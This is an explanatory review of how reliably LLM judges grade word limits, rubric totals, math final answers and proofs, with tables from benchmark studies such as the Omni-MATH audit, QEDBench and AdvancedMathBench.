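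The numerical rules were probably easier as well. IF-RewardBench counts "two different solutions" as a numerical constraint, and models rarely miscount two items. It puts keywords, on which QwQ-32B did badly in the pilot, in the content category. Judges also didn't have to find the constraints in the instruction, because the checklist listed them. When they had to compare whole answers without a checklist, the ranking score of GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.270 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 0.572 to 0.513.

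Still, the judges improved. When comparing the pilot's own pairs side by side, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.2% and GPT-5-mini 75.7%, against 57.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. All three had the same data and procedure, so the test's design can't explain these differences.

Wen and colleagues also measured the effect of reasoning and of voting in two models:

| Setting | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0.253 | 0.284 |
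| Reasoning on | 0.285 | 0.422 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 3 runs | 0.298 | 0.460 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 5 runs | 0.296 | 0.484 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 7 runs | 0.298 | 0.484 |
| Reasoning on, majority of 9 runs | 0.294 | 0.480 |

Reasoning raised GLM-4.6's ranking score by 0.138, and adding voting raised it further by less than half as much at best. Qwen3-32B gained little from either. For both models, using more than five runs improved results too little to justify the extra runs, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors recur on every run.

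These figures cover all constraints together, so they don't measure how much reasoning helped with numerical ones. The counting experiments described earlier suggest that reasoning helps a lot with counting, at least when the items differ and the model writes them out. Most likely, reasoning and stronger models made judges better at counting, while human labels revealed their weakness on style.

A weaker judge may also do less harm in practice than these scores suggest. Wen and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. Gemini 3 Flash's picks met 85.1% of the constraints on average, and Qwen2.5-72B's met 80.8%.

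### A 200-word limit

A judge that estimates word counts imprecisely is more likely to miss a small overrun than a large one. Suppose the limit is 200 words and the judge's count is normally distributed around the true length with a standard deviation of 10 words. A text of L words then passes with probability Φ((200 − L)/10), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For 205 words this is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. For 230 words it is Φ(−3), or about one in 740.

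The table's last column is for a judge with the same spread whose counts are also 10% too low on average, as both of Gemini 3.1 Pro's counts were in the example above.

| True length | Correct verdict | Passes, count right on average | Passes, count 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 words | pass | 98% | over 99% |
| 195 words | pass | 69% | 99% |
| 205 words | fail | 31% | 94% |
| 210 words | fail | 16% | 86% |
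| 220 words | fail | 2% | 58% |
| 230 words | fail | 0.1% | 24% |
| 250 words | fail | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

The unbiased judge wrongly fails 195-word texts as often as it wrongly passes 205-word ones. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs would make it wrongly pass a 205-word text less often, but would make the judge that counts too low pass that text even more often.

The same judge can therefore look excellent or poor depending on the test set. The unbiased judge has a TNR of 99.9% if every text over the limit has 230 words, but only 69% if they all have 205. SEQUOR's 98% detection rate for deliberate violations may not hold for a capable model's accidental ones, which are more likely to be only a few words over. Wen and colleagues did find that answers from stronger models were harder to judge.

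The standard deviation of 10 words is an assumption, and it may be too low for judges without reasoning. The five counts of the 88-word paragraph covered a range of 41 words. Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.3 standard deviations on average, which would put the standard deviation near 18 words. A leading model that writes out a numbered tally should have a standard deviation well below 10, and would then risk misjudging only texts within a few words of the limit.

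When an answer is very close to the limit, the result also depends on what counts as a word. The ecosystem paragraph has 88 words if "short-term" and "long-term" count as one word each, and 90 if they count as two. One of the sample checkers in *VERIF* splits the text at spaces, so it would return 88 every time. A judge might use either convention, and might switch between answers.

### Adding up rubric points

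Some evaluations also have the judge add up the final score. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) uses a benchmark built from 21 written papers of the Brazilian bar exam. Each paper has a legal essay worth 5 points and four questions worth 1.25 points each, and candidates need 6 of the 10 points to pass. The judge receives the official table of points, awards points for each item, adds them up and writes the total in double brackets for a program to read.

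The team first tried GPT-4o as the judge and compared its grades with those of human examiners on three real exam papers. GPT-4o added up the points incorrectly in both essays for which the study prints every item score. It reported 4.60 for the criminal law essay, where its item scores sum to 4.80, and 3.50 for the labour law essay, where they sum to 3.70. OpenAI's o1 had given the criminal law essay the same item scores and added them correctly, so the two judges' totals for that essay differed only because of GPT-4o's arithmetic error.

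GPT-4o also awarded 2.00 points on a question worth 1.25, because it graded both halves of the question when it should have graded only the second. This brought the candidate's total to 10.35 out of 10. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar mistake on another paper, then scaled its score down to fit and arrived at 0.34 points. A program that checks scores against the maximum would catch the 2.00 but not the 4.60, which is a possible score for an essay. To find that error, the program needs the item scores so that it can add them up again.

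These errors were small compared with disagreements about the law. On the civil law paper, o1 gave 7.50 points where the human examiners had given 6.10. An error of 0.20 changes the result only for a candidate close to the pass mark. Addition errors are also easier to fix, since a program can add up the points without any legal knowledge.

Pires and colleagues chose o1 for the benchmark and saw no such errors from it. They acknowledge that their manual check was not exhaustive and that their pipeline doesn't verify the sums or the range of each item score. One of their 84 published totals, 5.36, looks odd because the other 83 are all multiples of 0.05, as are the points in the sample scoring table. It may be a misprint, or o1 may have awarded a score that the official table doesn't allow.

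## How judges check calculations and final answers

When a judge grades mathematics with a reference answer, it only has to decide whether the candidate's final answer means the same thing. Strong judges do this well, often better than matching programs do. They are less reliable without a reference, when they have to work out whether the calculation is right. Their accuracy then depends on the problem, on the model that wrote the answer and on whether they could have solved the problem themselves.

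### Extraction and equivalence

To compare an answer with a reference, a program or judge first extracts the final answer from the response. Developers usually tell the model to put this answer in a box with a command in LaTeX, the standard notation for typing formulas. The program or judge then decides whether the extracted answer is equivalent to the reference, meaning that both represent the same mathematical object.

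The simplest programs compare the text of an answer with the text of the reference. They reject 0.5 if the reference is 1/2, and 1 + 2x if it is 2x + 1. Researchers still use such strict rules. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) labelled answers to the competition problems in the MATH benchmark with a rule that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. They acknowledge that the rule may mislabel equivalent answers.

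Symbolic programs treat the answers as formulas. *ASyMOB* (2025), a benchmark of algebra tasks, converts both answers into the format of SymPy, a software library for algebra, subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero. It also replaces the variables with random numbers and compares the results. For example, the difference between n(n+1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2 is zero once the program multiplies out the brackets, and both formulas equal 28 when n = 7.

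This method can still reject correct answers. The program may fail to read an answer that contains words or unusual LaTeX, or it may stop simplifying the difference between the two formulas before reaching zero. The method rarely accepts a wrong answer, because the difference between unequal formulas doesn't simplify to zero.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had two language models regrade 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a widely used matching program, had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of Prime Verifier's errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

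The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the program rejected. Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, and the program accepted at most about 774,000 of them. It therefore rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers, or somewhat more.

Judges do better on complicated answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. It examined 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and the matching program math-verify disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, and o3 matched the human labels in 94% of them. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) found failures in the popular frameworks Lighteval and SimpleRL and proposes replacing symbolic comparison with a judge.

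It makes sense to check answers with a program first and send only those it doesn't accept to LLM judges, because the program's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) accepted any answer that passed a SymPy check. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then voted on the rest, and the team inspected 30% of those cases by hand. One weakness is that all three judges were also among the 15 systems tested, so they sometimes graded their own answers.

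A judge also needs rules about which answers count as equivalent. The prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) has the judge grade only the final answer. The judge must write out the reference answer and the answer extracted from the response, then compare them before giving a verdict. Algebraically equal forms count as the same, the order of a set's elements doesn't matter, and a response without a clear final answer fails.

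### The Omni-MATH audit

A weak judge can also be poor at recognising equivalent answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited Omni-Judge in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. Omni-Judge is a low-cost model that the makers of the Omni-MATH benchmark trained to compare answers with references. The benchmark has 4,428 olympiad-level problems. The team set aside 247 that didn't suit this kind of grading, for instance because an image was missing or the problem asked for a proof. Five models answered the other 4,181, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

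| Model that answered | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |

The choice of judge changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini did, while Kimi K2 Thinking's score hardly changed. The gap between the judges was largest on the hardest quarter of the problems.

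The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. In 14 cases the error was in the benchmark, usually because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. In the remaining cases, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 and GPT-5 mini in 3. Omni-Judge therefore made 96.4% of these 84 errors, which is the study's headline figure.

Omni-Judge mostly failed to recognise equivalent answers. In one case, the two answers differed only in how far a fraction was simplified. In a much harder case, the reference was a sum, Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5's answer was n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. The mathematicians proved the two equal with the help of several language models. Substituting numbers would have been a quick test, since both formulas give 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 for n from 1 to 5.

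The 96.4% covers only disagreements, which made up 8% of GPT-5's answers, so it is not Omni-Judge's overall error rate. If the 100 cases were typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 6.5% of all the answers, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake, which the audit could not detect.

Most of these errors cancel out in GPT-5's total score. The judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, but their totals differ by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. A judge can give many wrong verdicts and still produce a nearly correct total. The errors did not cancel out in this way for Gemini 3 Pro.

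Better judges also make mistakes when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but omits (9, 2), which also works because 9² + 2² = 85 is divisible by 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 gave the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini, as the judge, rejected it because it was instructed to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, though for the wrong reasons.

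Neither judge handled unsuitable problems well. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 correctly replied that information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A stronger judge can't fix this kind of error if its only task is to compare a reply with a reference.

### A wrong set-up with correct arithmetic

When there is no reference answer, a judge can check the written steps, solve the problem itself or test the final answer against the conditions in the question. These methods can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the question is "A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" and the candidate answer is "20% of $40 is $8, and $40 + $8 = $48. The coat cost $48."

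A judge that recalculates each line finds that 0.20 × 40 is 8 and that 40 + 8 is 48, so it accepts the answer. Recalculating doesn't reveal the error in the set-up, which takes 20% of the sale price when the discount was 20% of the original price.

Suppose an item costs $40 after a 20% discount, and a response gives its original price as $48. A judge that first solves the problem writes 0.80p = 40 and gets p = 50. It rejects $48 because the answers differ, even if it never finds the faulty step. Testing the answer directly also works. A 20% discount on $48 is $9.60, which leaves $38.40 instead of $40.

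Reasoning models often solve the problem first and then look for their own result in the candidate answer, according to *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a study from June 2026. The verdict therefore depends on the judge's own solution. Suppose the correct answer is $50, but a candidate makes a set-up error and answers $48. If the judge makes the same error, it also gets $48 and accepts the wrong answer. If the judge makes a different mistake and gets $52, it rejects a candidate who correctly answered $50.

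### Is checking easier than solving?

The direct test of the coat's price shows why people often assume that checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. Multiplying two prime numbers is much quicker than finding them from their product, and checking a completed Sudoku is quicker than filling one in. A judge benefits from this difference only if it tests the answer directly.

In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested three fairly small open models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning) as judges of solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The answer x = −6 is easy to check, because substituting it makes both sides −17. The judges received each equation with a full solution and had to assess, among other things, whether the final answer was right. Some solutions used the usual method, while others used an unusual one, such as first doubling both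 sides.

The working does not affect whether −6 solves the equation, but it affected the verdicts. GPT-OSS 20B judged 97.7% of final answers correctly after the usual working and 76.3% after the unusual working. It mainly rejected more correct answers, as its TPR fell from 97.5% to 70.1% and its TNR from 98.1% to 88.6%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.7%. These models evidently did not judge answers only by substituting them into the equation.

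*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) compares how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they check solutions to the same tasks. Across several model families, checking was often less accurate than solving, including on multiple-choice questions, programming and problems with several steps.

This is surprising because a judge could ignore the candidate's working and solve the problem itself. Suppose it solves a problem correctly with probability s and accepts the candidate's answer only if it matches its own. It then accepts a correct answer with probability s. It rejects a wrong answer whenever its own answer is right or is a different wrong answer, so with probability at least s. If the judge compares answers reliably, it is therefore at least as accurate at checking as at solving. A judge that does worse is either not solving the problem properly or being misled by the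 candidate's solution.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* examines the gap in three ways:

- Epistemic bias: models are more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones.
- Perturbation insensitivity: models miss small errors in solutions that are otherwise correct.
- Rubric conditioning: models check more accurately when they have explicit criteria.

The first two describe a judge that accepts too much, like the one that passed the $48 answer. The third is closer to a remedy than a cause. In the coat example, a criterion such as "the discount applies to the original price" would direct the judge to the faulty step, but whoever writes that criterion has to know about the likely error.

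### When checking still helps

Checking can improve results even when it is less accurate than solving. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems, and a judge accepts 80% of its correct answers (TPR) and rejects 60% of its wrong ones (TNR). The judge's verdicts are right only 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6). But it correctly accepts 64% of all answers and wrongly accepts 8%, so 89% of the accepted answers are right. It also rejects 28% of all answers, more than half of which are correct.

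Filtering raises the share of correct answers whenever the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, that is, when TPR + TNR exceeds 100%. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this improvement "verifier gain", defined as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before filtering. In this example, it is 9 points. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well when a model kept trying, up to ten times, until the judge accepted an answer.

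The finding that models often check answers less accurately than they solve problems is consistent with studies in which checking helps. Those studies measure the benefit of checking, not how its accuracy compares with solving, and they find that the benefit varies greatly with the problem and with which models are paired.

### Hard problems and convincing errors

An early study of judges in mathematics found that they were less accurate on problems that are harder to solve. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to the same problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The judges were open models, from Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 74% on multiple-choice algebra (AQUA-RAT) and 61% on competition problems (MATH).

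The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct. They did worst when both were wrong. When only one was correct, they tended to choose the solution from the model that was better overall, even when it was wrong. In some pairings where the weaker model was right, they chose correctly less than 20% of the time.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the problem from the effect of the model that solved it. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, using each as both solver and judge. The tasks included 2,347 mathematics problems, and the judges had no reference answers.

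Harder problems mainly lowered the TPR, as judges rejected more correct answers. The TNR showed no clear trend. The judges' written reasoning suggests that this happened because they often worked out their own solution and compared the candidate's with it. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. The judge that calculated $52 for the coat made the same error.

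Stronger solvers mainly lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected (the TNR), because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes, whereas strong models more often made one early error, such as overlooking a case, and reasoned consistently from there.

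Wrong reference answers may explain part of this drop. A strong model makes fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong may be correct. Ballon and colleagues found 11 faulty references in their 100 disagreements, though faulty references would be expected to show up there. Still, wrong references alone are unlikely to explain a drop from 68% to 17%.

A drop of this size removes almost all the benefit of checking. If a solver is right 60% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 68% means that 81% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 21 points. With a TNR of 17%, only 62% are right, a gain of 2 points. A judge that worked well on last year's models may therefore be of little use with a stronger one.

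### The judge's own ability

Models that solve more problems are usually better judges, but Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship depends on how hard the problem is. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's solving ability on mathematics problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 65% on hard ones. On easy problems, it rose sharply once judges could solve about 90% of the problems themselves.

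Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking helped most when the judge came from a different family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

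One likely reason is that similar models make the same mistakes, as with a judge that also arrives at $48. Lu and colleagues suggest that the benefit of self-checking is also small because some models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for another check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

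Checking brought larger gains in mathematics and logic than on questions of fact, where the judge needs to know almost as much as the solver. But the gains were smaller for matrix multiplication than for Sudoku, because checking a matrix product took judges about as much work as calculating it.

A judge's verdict may also leave out information that the model has. Gulati and Wunder trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three open judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and compared it with the probability that each judge gave to the verdict "yes". When reviewers could examine only 5% of the answers, the classifier found more of the errors than this probability did in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. On MATH, some of the answers counted as errors may be correct answers that the strict matching rule rejected. The classifier also did worse on a benchmark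 it had not trained on, so it can't replace testing the judge on the task at hand.

### What is known about newer judges

The evidence for newer models is strongest where the judge has a reference. GPT-5 mini made few clear errors in the Omni-MATH audit, and Snopov and Magai used even newer judges. The largest studies of checking without a reference used models from 2024 and 2025. Zhou and colleagues confirmed their main trends with the larger Qwen3-235B, but neither they nor Lu and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026.

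Those models solve far more problems, so they should be better at judging school-level calculations. A judge that solves 99% of such problems could reach at least 99% accuracy by solving each one independently and comparing answers. It is less clear how well they judge solutions to problems near the limit of their ability, especially when an equally strong model wrote the solution.

Newer judges also misjudge how severely to penalise an error, a problem that doesn't come from an inability to calculate. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on solutions written by people. In 64 cases, Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the human score by at least two points. In 26 of these, the largest group, the disagreement was about the size of the penalty. The judge often gave partial credit for work that followed from a calculation error, while the human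 graders followed the rubric and gave none.

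## How judges grade solution steps and proofs

To grade solution steps or proofs, a judge has to follow the argument, because unsound reasoning can still produce a final answer that matches the reference, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. Judges err both by passing flawed arguments that look complete and by rejecting valid ones that leave out routine details.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

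Suppose the task is to find the sum of the first n odd numbers. A solution gives the answer n², based only on the cases 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². The answer is right, but three cases don't prove a formula for every n. A judge that only compares final answers gives this solution full marks.

Such solutions are common on hard problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve 146 competition problems that have a final answer. Mathematics graduate students then checked the reasoning in three rounds, each with a different reviewer. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 solutions (39.7%) were sound. A judge with only the reference answers to go on would have passed the other 59 solutions despite their flaws. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 of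 31 answers right, but none of those 13 solutions was sound. The main error was a logical fallacy in about 60% of the flawed solutions and a guess, like the one about odd numbers, in another 34%.

Guo and colleagues also tested how well judges detected flawed solutions, and F1 scores ranged from 52.9% for QwQ-32B to 83.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that rejected all 146 of the solutions above would score 75%, so these results are less impressive than they look.

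### How a correct answer sways the judge

A judge can miss a flaw because it is hard to see, or because the correct answer makes the judge less critical. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* separates these explanations by using flaws that should be easy to see. The team started from correct solutions to school and competition problems, and damaged the reasoning in four ways while keeping the answer:

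- They removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on something the question no longer gave.
- They shuffled the steps.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a language model write a circular argument for the answer.

Nine models graded the results from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaw, after seeing six graded examples. Each could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, and each scored below 3 at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When only the reasoning was wrong, OpenAI's o1 marked down 25.2% of the solutions and GPT-5 marked down 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

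The team gave the same task to 195 American adults, who marked down 74.5% of such solutions although they solved only 80.8% of the problems themselves. The adults' problems all came from the easier, grade-school set, so the comparison favours people. Newer models have improved, and Claude Fable 5 scored higher than the human average even though its problems were harder.

Models detected most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did badly when a step was missing. People were also close to chance on missing steps. Some of these errors may be disagreements about standards, since whether a gap counts as a flaw depends on what a reader can fill in, although graders were instructed to mark such gaps down.

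One problem asks how many trucks Jeff has if he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the answer must be 20 because 20 fits. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which does not appear in the solution. The grade is more defensible than the study suggests, since the solution does mention that doubling 20 gives the number of cars needed to reach 60 vehicles, but the judge still supplied the derivation itself.

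In their written reasoning on many flawed solutions, the judges first solved the problem and found the same answer, then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. This finding is rough, because another language model classified the reasoning and agreed with human labels in only 74% of 100 checked cases.

Stronger evidence comes from the internal activity of four open models. For one of them, GPT-oss-20B, the team trained a simple classifier to tell sound solutions from unsound ones. The classifier was right 89% of the time on solutions that the model had graded correctly, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed. As the model reasoned about one of these flawed solutions, the classifier's estimate that the solution was sound rose from about 0.5 to over 0.8.

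The team then changed the final answer in a flawed solution, for instance from 20 to 21, and recorded the model's internal activity at that point in the text. They inserted this activity while the model graded the original solution, so the text still ended in 20 but the model processed the answer as 21. Depending on the model, this reversed 52% to 86% of the wrong acceptances, about as many as changing the written answer did (51% to 87%).

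The correct answer is one cause of the wrong verdict, at least in these open models. The experiment does not show that the judge would otherwise notice the flaw, because the wrong answer, 21, is reason enough to reject the solution.

### Pass rates of experts and judges in QEDBench

A proof problem usually states its conclusion, so even a flawed proof ends with the correct statement. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested how judges grade proofs in university mathematics. They collected 272 problems in ten subjects and reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful. Five models each wrote a proof for every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs.

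The team recruited 48 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with two experts per problem where possible. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows only minor gaps in the exposition. Seven judges then graded the same proofs, and the table shows results for three of these judges. The two approximate figures follow from the other numbers in their rows and the experts' pass rate.

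| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancel out. It wrongly passed 12.8% of all proofs and wrongly failed 8.3%, so its pass rate is only 4.5 points above theirs. The pass rate alone does not show that it accepted two in five flawed proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both kinds, although its pass rate is further from the experts'.

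Whether judges scored proofs too high or too low also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 points higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 points higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts did. Judges did not noticeably favour proofs by models from their own family.

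Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether a stricter rubric would help. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.69 under a rubric that assumed expert knowledge, and at 0.67 under a course rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. The team concludes that improving the instructions brings diminishing returns. The evidence for this is weak because the experts graded only with the first rubric, so a judge that followed the second faithfully would have given scores further from theirs.

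### Right verdicts for wrong reasons in AdvancedMathBench

A judge can also reject a flawed proof for a reason unrelated to the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked the judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. Its test contains 888 AI-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral exams and similar sources. Experts separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. They checked each proof to the end because an early error is often trivial and a later one fatal.

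Each judge gave a verdict and an explanation, and another language model compared both with the experts' notes. This comparison agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The summary score, which the study calls balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), so it is low if either rate is low.

| Judge | TPR, verdict only | TNR, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict only | TNR, verdict and reasons | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
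|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0% | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro achieved the study's headline score of 65.1, which required correct reasons as well as correct verdicts. The best score on verdicts alone is 76.0. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but adequately explained the problem in only 55.1% of them, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. This matters little for filtering out bad proofs, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the explanations to give a student feedback or correct a proof.

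These rates probably overstate how often judges err on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller judge had given inconsistent verdicts over repeated runs and dropped those that were trivial to judge.

GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs. In 74 of them, it missed a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument. In another 25, it missed a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, even though it rarely made structural errors in its own proofs.

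A model's ability to write proofs is still linked to its ability to judge them. Kong and colleagues had data on both proving and judging for 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). With only 11 models, these correlations are rough.

Training a judge specifically for proofs helped more than using a stronger general model. The judge, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, accepted a proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs kept out of the training data, it accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5.

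### When correct proofs are rare

A fairly high TNR is not enough if nearly all the candidate proofs are wrong. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (November 2025), Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues described trying to automate their own grading with GPT-5. They had used OpenAI's weaker GPT-OSS model to generate 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them.

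GPT-5 judged 41 of the 48 proofs correctly, or 85.4% (the study mistakenly gives 87.2%). But every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed this, as one would expect of a blind spot.

If 5 of 100 proofs are correct, a judge that accepts all 5 and also accepts wrong proofs at GPT-5's rate will pass about 14 of the other 95. Only about a quarter of the proofs it accepts will then be correct. Correct proofs are usually rare when a model makes many attempts at a problem near the limit of its ability. GPT-5's rate is uncertain because it comes from one model's proofs of two problems, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice as high.

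Accuracy on a proof benchmark can also come from cues unrelated to the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a simple rule for a public set of 292 graded proofs. It marks a proof wrong if the problem mentions a triangle, right if the text contains a three-hyphen divider, and wrong otherwise. The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with that divider. A judge could rely on the same cues, so a good score on such a set is weak evidence that it can follow a proof.

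### Pupils' work and AI-written solutions

Most tests of LLM judges use AI-written solutions, but schools would use the judges to grade work by people. *RealMath-Eval* tests judges on both. It contains 224 answers by high-school pupils to 14 exam problems, and 224 solutions to the same problems by language models imitating students. Human experts graded both sets, and four LLM judges then graded them using a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric.

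| Judge | Same score as expert, AI solutions | Same score, pupils' work | Off by 2 or more points, AI solutions | Off by 2 or more points, pupils' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the pupils' work. Ambiguity in the rubric can't explain errors of this size, because when a second person regraded 50 of the pupils' answers, the two human graders agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points or more.

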